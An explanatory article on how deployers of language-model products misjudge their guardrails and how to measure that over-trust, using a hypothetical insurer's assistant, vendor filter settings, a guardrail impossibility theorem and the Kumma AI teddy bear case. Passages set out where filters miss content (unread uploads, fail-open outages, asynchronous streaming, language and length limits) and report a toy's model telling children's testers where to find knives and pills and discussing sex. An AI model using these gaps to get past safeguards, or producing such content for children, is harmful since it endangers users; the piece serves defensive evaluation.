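# Over-trust in AI guardrails: how deploying organisations misjudge their safeguards, and how to measure it

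## What guardrails do and what over-trusting them means

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, changes or escalates anything that breaks a policy. Many companies, called deployers, now build products on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A deployer usually gets its guardrails from a vendor, which may also supply the model. Guardrails are one kind of safeguard, a term for any measure against harm. Other safeguards include the refusals a vendor trains into the model and the limits a deployer places on what the model can access.

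A deployer over-trusts a safeguard when it believes the safeguard protects better than measurement shows. Deployers rely on this belief when they decide whether a person reviews the replies, whether the assistant may pay out money, and whether to launch the product at all. A filter that misses one in five forbidden requests can be useful to a team that knows the figure and has planned around it, but it is dangerous if the team thinks it misses one in a hundred.

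### One request through the layers

A hypothetical insurer has a website assistant built on a vendor's model. The assistant answers questions about cover and can amend and submit claims. The insurer forbids it to help with false claims or reveal another customer's records. A customer writes that a pipe burst two days before his cover began, and asks the assistant to change the date on his claim and resubmit it.

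An input filter checks a message before it reaches the main model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, classifies these filters by technique (fixed rules, trained classifiers or language models that judge the text) and by how much text they judge at once, from single word fragments to a whole message or conversation. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), most closed models, which customers reach only through the vendor's interface, include some built-in protection, such as input and output filters. A deployer that downloads an open model has to assemble more of this protection itself.

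If the filter allows the message, the model receives it along with the system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions. These might tell the assistant never to alter the facts of a claim. The system prompt is a safeguard but not a guardrail, because nothing outside the model enforces it, so it works only as far as the model follows it.

The model itself may also refuse a request, because the vendor has trained it to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training favours the kind they rate well. Vendors add adversarial training, which exposes the model to attempts at misuse and teaches it to refuse them. A vendor that sells to every industry will have trained hardest against the harms they all share, and has probably never considered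 the insurer's rule on the date of a burst pipe.

If the model drafts a helpful reply anyway, an output filter, typically from the same vendor as the input filter, reads the draft before the customer sees it. Here, most of the damage would come from the assistant resubmitting the claim rather than from the reply, so the last layer checks actions. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* tests this kind of check on agents that write and run software. In the 2026 study, a model scores each proposed action against a list of rules, and a score of 0.5 or more on a rule that forbids something counts as a flag. The insurer would have to write most of its own rules, because only the insurer knows which amendments to a claim are legitimate. It could also set a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside any model. For example, if the assistant's account has no permission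 to change a date of loss, the assistant can't change one, however the request is worded.

A request causes harm only when every layer lets it through. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model also produces the harmful content. They report the share of attempts that pass the guardrail separately from the share that end in harm. A team that looks only at the share that end in harm may credit its guardrail with refusals that the model made. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the guardrail's own share of the refusals ranged from 0% to 99%. If a deployer at the low end of that range switches to a more compliant model, it will lose the protection that the old model's refusals provided.

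### How a score becomes a verdict

A guard model is a guardrail that is a trained classifier or a language model. It typically produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. If the guard model gives the burst-pipe message 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter blocks the message at a threshold of 0.5 and allows it at 0.7, although the guard model is the same in both cases.

Commercial products often present the same mechanism in words. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, assigns every input and response one of four confidence levels, from NONE to HIGH, in each of six categories, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The customer separately chooses a filter strength. At HIGH strength the service blocks content even when its confidence is LOW, as AWS's *Options for handling harmful content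 detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. High strength therefore means a low threshold, which is easy to get backwards. The service also has a detect mode, which evaluates traffic without taking action. This is useful for a trial, but the filter provides no protection if someone forgets to change the mode afterwards.

At each threshold, a guardrail catches a certain share of forbidden cases and flags a certain share of permissible cases by mistake. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) calls this pair of shares the operating point. A vendor's detection figure applies to one operating point, so a deployer that runs the same guard model at another threshold cannot assume that the figure still holds.

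Developers often set a classifier's threshold by first choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. In early experiments described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots, and then measured how well it resisted attacks. One of their designs uses two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic, passing about a tenth of it to a more accurate second classifier. A flag at the first stage therefore only triggers a second check, which the customer doesn't notice.

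### The error rates and the trust gap

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of policy-breaking cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of permissible cases it blocks.

miss rate = forbidden cases allowed ÷ all forbidden cases

false alarm rate = permissible cases blocked ÷ all permissible cases

Vendors tend to quote the detection rate rather than the miss rate; a 95% detection rate means a 5% miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) expresses the same quantities as conditional probabilities: the chance that the filter passes a malicious input, and the chance that it passes a benign one. Most misreadings of a vendor's figures start with forgetting that these two rates have different denominators.

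Neither rate means much without the other. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, which proposes how to test defences against impersonation, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) point out that a system could prevent a high share of attacks by intervening in every interaction. A guardrail can also return no verdict, because the service is down or too slow. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* counts such an error on a hazardous action as a miss, and a deployer should do the same if its product lets traffic through when the filter returns no verdict.

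An operator cannot read either error rate off a dashboard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), written by the developers of a guardrail in live use, explains that allow and block rates help them pick cases to investigate, but that measuring error rates requires examples whose correct label is known. A filter that blocks 1.5% of traffic may be catching nearly all the forbidden requests or hardly any.

Coverage is the share of the product's traffic that a safeguard inspects before that traffic takes effect. It limits how much the safeguard can catch. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, two guard models that read only text blocked none of 100 harmful inputs that arrived as images, and none of 200 harmless ones, because the images never reached them. Both models told harmful from harmless typed text well enough. An insurer whose customers upload photographs and scanned letters could have the same problem. If its filter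 catches 95% of the forbidden requests it reads, but a fifth of all forbidden requests arrive in files it never reads, it catches 76% of the total and misses 24%.

When a system has several guardrail layers in sequence, harm depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of policy-breaking cases that every layer lets through. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates gives the joint rate only if the layers fail independently, and they may not.

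The trust gap measures over-trust as the measured miss rate minus the miss rate that the team believed, in percentage points. If the insurer's team believes that its filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and a test finds 15%, the trust gap is 10 points. A negative gap means that the team has underrated its filter and may be paying for controls it does not need. Because the gap depends on the team's belief as well as the filter's performance, a poor filter has a gap of zero if the team knows its miss rate, and an excellent one has a positive gap if the team believes that it never fails. Percentage points can also understate the practical difference. In the insurer's case, a gap of 10 points means that three times as many forbidden requests get through as the team believed.

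Over-trust in this sense differs from over-reliance, which researchers have studied for much longer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as users relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, for example by accepting a wrong answer. A policyholder over-relies on an insurer's assistant if she accepts its mistaken account of her cover. The insurer's staff over-trust the filter if they wrongly believe it would have stopped that account from reaching her. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. The two don't always match, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Similarly, a deployer may depend on a filter it privately doubts because the launch date leaves no time for anything better. Its conduct is then weak evidence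 of its beliefs, so anyone who wants to know what miss rate it believes the filter has must ask.

### The insurer's numbers

The insurer's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and 500 of them contain a forbidden request. The vendor reports 95% detection and 1% false alarms. We assume for now that both figures hold on the insurer's own traffic and that the filter reads all of it.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
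|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Permissible conversation | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

The filter catches 475 (95%) of the 500 impermissible conversations and misses 25. It also blocks 995 (1%) of the 99,500 permissible ones. Of its 1,470 blocks, 475 are correct, or about 32%, so about two-thirds of the customers it stops have done nothing wrong. Some will have typed the wrong date on a claim and want to correct it, in words very close to those of the man with the burst pipe.

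Psychologists call the failure to expect this the base-rate fallacy. The share of correct blocks, or precision, depends on how common forbidden requests are as well as on the filter:

precision = (detection rate × b) ÷ (detection rate × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of conversations that contain a forbidden request, which is 0.5% for the insurer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a similar example with a higher base rate and a weaker detector. If 8 in 100 queries are malicious, and the detector classifies 90% of both malicious and benign queries correctly, only 44% of its flags are correct. The insurer's better filter would reach 89% precision at an 8% base rate. If forbidden requests were ten times rarer than the insurer assumes, at 50 a month, the filter's precision would fall below 5%. Ho and colleagues therefore want precision reported only alongside an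 explicit base rate for the deployment. A vendor cannot supply that base rate, because it depends on the deployer's customers.

The 995 wrongly blocked conversations come to about 33 a day, and many of those customers will complain, phone the call centre or give up. Staff who review the blocks will find most of them mistaken and may stop reading closely. Nobody complains about the 25 misses, because customers who got what they wanted have no reason to. The insurer therefore hears constantly about wrongful blocks and almost never about misses, which puts it under steady pressure to raise the filter's threshold so that it blocks fewer conversations.

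Suppose it does, and the false alarm rate halves to 0.5% while detection falls to 85%. Wrongful blocks drop to about 500 a month and precision rises to 46%, so every figure the insurer can easily see has improved, but misses have risen from 25 to 75. If the team still believes the 95% detection rate in the procurement slide deck, a trust gap of 10 points has opened even though the team trusts the guardrail no more than before.

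Vendors feel the same pressure at much lower refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of their system refused 0.38% of production traffic and that this limited its viability. The insurer's filter blocks almost four times that share. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had retuned the filters on Fable 5, which had been handing too many harmless biology questions to a less capable model. In its tests, the change cut these hand-overs by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, a later model with stronger cyber capabilities, Anthropic judged the risk higher and accepted more false alarms, choosing a wider safety margin and saying that some benign uses would stay blocked.

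A vendor can retrain a filter's classifier to reduce both false alarms and misses. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a newer system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic and was also the most robust they had tested. A deployer that can only move the threshold must accept more misses to get fewer false alarms.

### Accidental misuse and determined attack

Current safeguards range from very good to poor, depending on what they face. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past Anthropic's newer system, no tester found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. That system guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show how well it would block other misuse, such as insurance fraud. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two guard models blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries,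 with false alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%, while a third product blocked 46% and raised almost no false alarms. Performance can also drop sharply on unseen prompts, as it did for one guard model in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), whose score fell from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Much of this spread comes from the difference between people who make a forbidden request by accident and people who do so deliberately. François and colleagues distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional harms, which include those from users who misuse a system without knowing it. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm but weaker against attacks optimised to defeat them. They add that evidence on how safeguards perform across varied real-world uses remains limited.

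Accidental misuse and determined attacks also call for different units of measurement. Accidental misuse behaves like a random draw from ordinary traffic, so a deployer can label a sample of conversations and estimate the share that the filter misses. That share will be similar next month if the customers are similar. A determined attacker chooses what to send and can try again. Even if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent, and the miss rate on ordinary traffic gives no safe bound on their success.

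Testers therefore tend to measure resistance to attack by the effort a successful attack takes. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts and the hours people needed to find them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found a way round every system they tested.

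The insurer's 500 forbidden requests a month come from both kinds of sender. Most may come from customers who are trying to get away with something or have misunderstood the rules, and for them 25 misses a month is a reasonable estimate if the vendor's figures hold. If ten come from people who make a living from false claims, the 95% detection rate is little help in predicting how many of those ten will get through. The insurer needs a separate estimate for them, in hours of effort and pounds lost per success.

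## Finding out what a vendor's safeguard covers

The insurer's estimate of 25 misses a month assumes that its filter inspects every conversation. The insurer can check this with its own engineers and the vendor's documents before it labels any test cases. It needs a coverage inventory, a table with one row for every path by which text, files or tool results enter or leave the product. For each path, the team records which guardrail inspects it, in which languages and up to what length, whether the inspection finishes before the content takes effect, and what happens if the guardrail returns no result.

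### Listing the paths

The team should follow one request of each kind through the product, from the customer's screen to the model and back, rather than start with the vendor's diagram of its service, which shows only where the filter can be placed. Microsoft provides a useful checklist. On Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, a guardrail can inspect an agent (a model that uses tools) at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

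The insurer's assistant has paths at all four points. Customers type messages, but they also upload letters and photographs, which may reach the model through different code. The assistant fetches claim records containing free text that customers and repair firms wrote. It proposes changes to claims. It replies in the chat window and also sends confirmation emails, which leave the product as tool calls, so a filter on chat replies never reads them. A first draft of the insurer's inventory might look like this:

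| Path | Inspected by | Languages tested | Longest text per check | Timing | If the check gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Input filter | Eight | 10,000 characters | Before the model reads it | Message goes through |
| Scanned letter or photograph | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| Claim record | Input filter | Eight | 10,000 characters | Before the model reads it | Record goes through |
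| Change to a claim | Insurer's own action rules | Any | Any | Before the change | Change stops |
| Chat reply | Output filter | Eight | 10,000 characters | Before the customer sees it | Reply goes through |
| Confirmation email | Output filter | Eight | 10,000 characters | Before sending | Email goes out |

Each entry records only what someone believes about how the system is connected until the team tests it. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an overview of the company's filtering service, customers can upload their own lists of blocked terms. A team with such a feature could add a nonsense word to the list and send it through every path. If the product blocks the word in a typed message but not in an uploaded letter, the letters are not reaching the filter. A block shows only that the filter received the text. The team has to measure separately whether the filter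 would recognise a request to backdate a claim.

The inventory should also record which company's classifier each guardrail uses. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), release notes from an automation software company, lists new guardrails for harmful content and intellectual property leaks, both "powered by Azure AI Content Safety", a Microsoft service. If a deployer runs UiPath's harmful-content guardrail in front of a model with Microsoft's own filter, its inventory will have two entries, but both may use the same classifier and miss the same harmful content.

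### Settings, languages and lengths

On a platform like Foundry, much of the coverage depends on default settings. Microsoft gives every model a default guardrail, and an agent inherits whatever guardrail its model has. But if a team assigns the agent its own guardrail, that replaces the model's entirely. In Microsoft's example, a team sets up violence detection on a model's inputs and outputs, then builds an agent on that model with a guardrail that checks for violence only in the user's messages and the final reply. Nothing then scans the agent's tool calls or the tools' responses for violence. Some controls also work only on models. A check that a reply matches its source documents, for instance, has no effect on an agent, even if it appears in the agent's guardrail.

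The names of settings can also mislead. In Microsoft's table of severity levels, the Low setting is described as flagging content "at low severity and above" but labelled the least restrictive, while High is described as flagging only the most severe content but labelled the most restrictive. The labels are reversed, since the setting that flags more content is the more restrictive one. An engineer who relied on them and chose High for safety would let low- and medium-severity content through. On Amazon Bedrock, however, HIGH strength is the strictest setting. A team can check how its filter behaves in minutes by sending a mildly violent sentence at each setting and seeing which ones block it.

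A guardrail may read a path without checking for what the deployer has forbidden. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes core classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A polite request to change the date of a burst pipe falls into none of these categories. Optional detectors check for attempts to override the model's instructions, for known copyrighted text and for personal information in replies. The personal information detector helps only partly with the insurer's rule against revealing other customers' records. It can recognise an address, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the address belongs to the customer who asked.

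The insurer could define a custom category for false claims, but Microsoft supports custom categories in English only. Microsoft has trained and tested its main content classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Its product page still listed the same eight in August 2026. The main classifiers can work in other languages, but the quality may vary. If a tenth of the insurer's customers write in Spanish, the insurer's custom category does not cover their messages, even though the general filter does.

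Length limits differ by feature in the same way. According to Microsoft's overview, a deployer calling the service directly can send up to 10,000 characters per call to the main text classifiers but only 1,000 to a custom category. Longer text has to be split, so a 30,000-character claim file needs three calls for the general filter and thirty for the insurer's own rule. A false claim may also be apparent only from comparing page one with page nine, which the filter can't do if it receives them in separate calls.

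These figures change. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, which describes the service's capabilities and limits, gave a general text limit of 1,000 characters per call, a tenth of the later figure. The inventory should therefore give the title and date of the document behind each entry, so that someone can check the entry again when the vendor updates the service.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives no detection rate for the service as a whole, because performance depends on the customer's use and data. It tells customers to evaluate the service on real data before deployment and to keep monitoring it afterwards. It also warns that the service may be unable to judge content in context, and recommends using it to support human judgement instead of fully automating decisions. Warnings that a system "might not be perfectly accurate" don't help a team estimate its own miss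 rate, because they apply equally to a filter that misses one forbidden request in a thousand and one that misses half.

### Checks that finish late or never run

Many assistants stream their replies, showing text as the model writes it. A filter can check each part before the customer sees it, which slows the reply, or while the customer is reading. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both modes for Amazon Bedrock. The first, called synchronous mode, is the default. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each part immediately and scans it in the background. If it finds a violation, it blocks the parts that follow, but the customer may already have seen the offending text.

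Asynchronous mode also doesn't support masking, which replaces sensitive information such as an account number with a placeholder. An insurer that relies on masking to protect customers' details would lose that protection by changing one setting to make replies appear faster. Text sent before its scan finishes counts as uncovered, even though the filter's logs will show that it scanned every word.

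Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, offers a similar choice. Microsoft recommends the default, which holds text back until the filter has checked it, for products such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter where speed is critical and the application can remove text after displaying it, as in internal development tools. The insurer's assistant belongs in the first group because it serves customers in a regulated industry and cannot take back a confirmation email.

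Sometimes the filter doesn't run. According to Microsoft, if Azure OpenAI's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. Engineers call this "failing open". The application receives the usual success code, along with an error message in the part of the response that normally holds the filter's results. An application that checks only the success code will treat an unfiltered reply like any other. Microsoft therefore advises developers to check for the error message, and an application that finds it can withhold the reply or send it to a person for review.

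For a product like the insurer's, brief filter failures matter less than a path the filter doesn't cover. If the filter failed to run in one conversation in 200, about 500 conversations a month would go unfiltered, and on average two or three of them would contain a forbidden request. A day's outage would leave about 17 such requests unfiltered. The insurer might accept that risk for chat replies, where the alternative is to leave customers without an answer. It has less reason to accept it for changes to claims, which can wait an hour.

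By design, Microsoft's filters don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, so an insurer that adds a telephone line should give it a separate row in the inventory. Microsoft also monitors Azure OpenAI for use that may break its product terms, and may act against a customer as a result. A deployer should not list this monitoring as a check on each reply unless Microsoft states in its documentation that the monitoring can stop a reply.

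### What a gap costs

Suppose the insurer finds that 10% of its traffic consists of scanned letters that no filter reads. If forbidden requests are as common in the letters as elsewhere, the input filter's detection rate across all traffic is

0.90 × 95% = 85.5%

Of the 500 forbidden requests a month, 50 arrive in letters, which the filter doesn't read, so all of them get through. The filter misses 5% of the other 450, or about 22. The total is between 72 and 73, nearly three times the 25 that the insurer expected. The filter therefore catches 85.5% of all forbidden requests. If the team still believes the vendor's 95%, it has a trust gap of 9.5 points, although the vendor's figure is correct for everything the filter reads. Buying a better filter would barely help, since even a perfect one would catch only 90% of all forbidden requests.

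The calculation uses the share of all traffic that goes unread, which the insurer can count. But detection depends on the share of forbidden requests that goes unread, which may be quite different. Letters often contain the evidence for a claim, so they may also contain more than their share of false evidence. If 30% of forbidden requests arrived in letters, detection would fall to 66.5%. The insurer could quickly review a few hundred letters to find out whether the true share is closer to 30% or to the letters' share of all traffic.

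The insurer could close this gap by no longer accepting letters through the assistant, by sending them to staff, or by extracting their text and passing it through the input filter before it reaches the model. It chooses the last option and uses a nonsense word to confirm that the filter receives the text. All of the insurer's traffic now goes through the filter, but the insurer still has to measure how well the filter handles smudged handwriting.

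### Why no guardrail can promise perfection in general

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that for some policies, even with full coverage, no filter can block every forbidden output and nothing else. It also identifies those policies.

One theorem about AI guardrails defines a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict, block or pass. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, for every text and in a finite number of steps, whether the text is forbidden. According to the theorem, if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

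If an algorithm can decide the policy, a guard that runs it is perfect. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. They can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce every text. They then run the guard on the text, and its answer is correct by assumption. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect guard.

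The same reasoning shows that a guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, someone could in principle list and correct them, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. Any guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A list of banned phrases is decidable, since a program can search any text for them, but a ban on computer programs that will ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. A program might carry out a long calculation first and do harm only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a calculation will finish (the halting problem). Amer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their mathematics follows from this result and other known theorems. Their contribution is to state what these theorems imply for guardrails, and under which assumptions.

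The theorem assumes a model that can produce every text, so it doesn't apply to a real product whose model stops at a maximum length. Such a model has only finitely many possible outputs, so a list of the correct verdict for each one would, in principle, be a perfect guard. But if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct such a guard for every length limit.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a guard errs in practice, because infinitely many mistakes can all fall on texts that no customer will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that misses nothing and wrongly blocks an arbitrarily small share of outputs. For example, a guard could list a finite set of outputs that makes up 99% of what the model will produce, pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through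 and would block a permitted output less than 1% of the time. Nobody could build this guard for a real assistant, which rarely writes the same reply twice, but its existence means that the theorem is compatible with any average error rate above zero. So neither a deployer criticising its filter nor a vendor excusing one can use the proof to argue that the filter must be poor.

For determined attackers, whose success an average error rate cannot predict, Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the loss:

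expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an adversary, σ is the chance that an adversary obtains a forbidden output, and λ is the smallest loss that would result. If ten of the insurer's 100,000 monthly conversations are with professional fraudsters, five of those ten produce a forbidden output, and each of the five costs at least £2,000, the expected loss is at least £10,000 a month, or 10p per conversation.

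The insurer's rule against helping with false claims has a more basic problem than undecidability, because the customer's message may not contain the evidence needed to apply it. Whether the customer with the burst pipe is lying depends on when the pipe burst. An honest customer correcting a mistake could write the same words, so no fixed set of forbidden texts captures the rule. More computation can't establish the date, so applying the rule would take outside evidence, which a plumber's invoice might provide.

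Rules about actions can be easier to enforce. Amer and colleagues also analyse monitors, which watch a program as it runs and can stop it before each action. Perfect enforcement is possible if the policy names the forbidden actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop any of them. "The assistant may not change a date of loss" is a policy of this kind, which is a good reason to enforce it with a hard limit. For policies defined by meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. A deployer could ask its vendor for a figure in the same form.

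### The Kumma bear and the deployer's share of the work

Vendors' usage policies should be kept with the inventory because they set out which protections the vendor expects the deployer to provide. It can be hard for outsiders to tell who is responsible for which protections, as the example of Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear, shows. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold the bear with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its default model, and owners could select other models through a web page.

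For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, three of which worked well enough to test fully. One of the three, Kumma, told the researchers where in a house to find knives, pills and matches when it ran GPT-4o, and explained how to light a match when it ran a model from the French company Mistral. It tended to give some information and then change the subject in short exchanges about mature topics, but in conversations of ten minutes to an hour it discussed sexual practices in detail and raised new ones unprompted. The other two toys refused more consistently, although both said where to find some household hazards.

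The testers were adults, some of them persistent, and the toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the results show what Kumma could do but don't give a miss rate. They do suggest adding a column to the inventory for conversation length. Murray and colleagues note that OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A deployer whose product invites children to chat for an hour should record how long a conversation its safeguards have been shown to handle.

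OpenAI's usage policies required developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to age-inappropriate sexual or violent content. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it gives developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but the researchers could not establish whether developers had to use those tools, or whether any toymaker did. FoloToy, unlike some of its competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails. OpenAI later told Mashable that its licensees are solely responsible for what their products say (*ChatGPT in children's toys*, 2026).

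The policy did little to control who could build such a toy. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with several AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the intended product. Only Anthropic asked whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each.

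OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies within days of the November report, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy's chief executive told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn the bear and its other AI products for a safety audit (Bacon, *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, 2025). The bear was back on sale before the end of the month.

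Sources disagree on whether OpenAI also restored FoloToy's access. Landymore inferred in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that it had, because FoloToy's web page now offered GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI told Mashable in January 2026 that it had not reversed the suspension, and later told PIRG that access was still revoked. It did not explain how its models could appear on FoloToy's page.

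When PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, the bear deflected the questions about matches and sex that it had answered before. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* credits stricter content rules and new safeguards in the company's own cloud software. The model behind the bear may also have changed, so the retest cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the model. PIRG's 2026 report still found that two of seven AI toys gave sexually explicit information and directions to dangerous household items, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers Lurking* reports that Amazon has since begun removing most AI chatbot toys for children from its US site and now requires brands to get approval before selling them.

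The public evidence on Kumma doesn't establish that FoloToy trusted a safeguard that failed. FoloToy may have had no filter on the bear's replies and relied on the model's trained refusals. It may also have had a filter that checked these conversations but failed to flag them, or one that wasn't applied to them. A coverage inventory from before the launch would help distinguish these explanations. Showing over-trust would also require knowing how much protection FoloToy's staff believed they had, which neither PIRG's report nor the press coverage records.

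## Recording what the team believes before the test

To calculate a trust gap, a deployer needs both a test result and a record of what its team believed before the test. The insurer has finished its coverage inventory and is about to test its input filter. Before anyone sees a result, it should ask the people responsible for the product what they expect the test to find, and store their answers where nobody can change them. This takes each person perhaps half an hour. Once people know the result, they can't reliably report what they had expected.

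### Why memory is a poor substitute

People who learn an outcome tend to misremember what they had expected, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* describes how researchers usually measure it. They ask an obscure question, such as how many muscles a person uses to talk, and a participant guesses, say, 30. Later they reveal the answer, 72, and ask the participant to recall the original guess. The recalled guess tends to be closer to 72 than the original was. The bias occurs even when researchers ask people to ignore the correct answer.

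Hindsight bias can also make an outcome seem more foreseeable or more inevitable than it did before, but these effects are less consistent. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse of the usual pattern, yet their memory of their own expectations still shifted towards the outcome. The shift in memory is the effect that would distort a trust gap. If the insurer's product manager expected a 5% miss rate, sees a result of 15% and sincerely remembers expecting 10%, her trust gap will appear to be 5 percentage points instead of 10.

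A written forecast also helps the team interpret the result. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt set up a platform to collect predictions of research findings before a study begins. Without such predictions, people judge how new a finding is only after they know it, as Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* explains. Vivalt argued in The Conversation that a result that surprises experts is informative in itself, partly because it may point to a fault in the study's design. If five colleagues independently expected a miss rate of about 5% and the test finds 15%, the insurer should first check the test's labels and the filter's settings. If both are correct, the forecasts show that the team overestimated its filter.

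### What "very confident" leaves out

Asking each person to estimate the filter's miss rate takes longer than asking whether they are confident in it, but only the estimate can be compared with the test result. People attach different numbers to the same words. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person might use "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another a chance of at least 75%. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the filter misses 5% of forbidden requests and an executive who thinks it misses 0.1% could both call themselves very confident. If a test then found a miss rate of 5%, only the executive would have over-trusted the filter.

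Confidence in a product can also be justified when its filter is poor. A security analyst might believe that the filter misses 20% of forbidden requests and still be very confident in the product, because staff approve every change to a claim. Her colleague might have no confidence in the filter because he believes it misses 30%. If the true figure is 15%, both have underrated it. If asked how confident they were, they would answer at opposite ends of the scale, and neither answer would show that they had underrated the filter.

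### Asking for numbers

The insurer chooses two engineers who work on the assistant, its product manager, a security analyst, and the executive who will approve the launch. Each answers three questions alone and in writing.

1. Of every 100 forbidden requests that customers send in an ordinary month, how many does the input filter let through at its current settings?
2. What are the lowest and highest figures you would consider plausible, and how sure are you that the true figure lies between them?
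3. Here are some test cases. Will the filter block each one, yes or no, and what is the probability that it will?

The first question needs careful wording. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, which covers expert judgement in food safety, requires a well-defined quantity in every method it describes. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, and the answers to them varied widely as a result.

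When asked for a filter's miss rate, one person may estimate it for the filter alone and another for the whole product, including the model's own refusals. A third may give the share of all conversations that contain a missed request, which for the insurer is about 200 times smaller than the miss rate. The question above is also limited to ordinary customers, because the miss rate for determined attackers has to be estimated separately.

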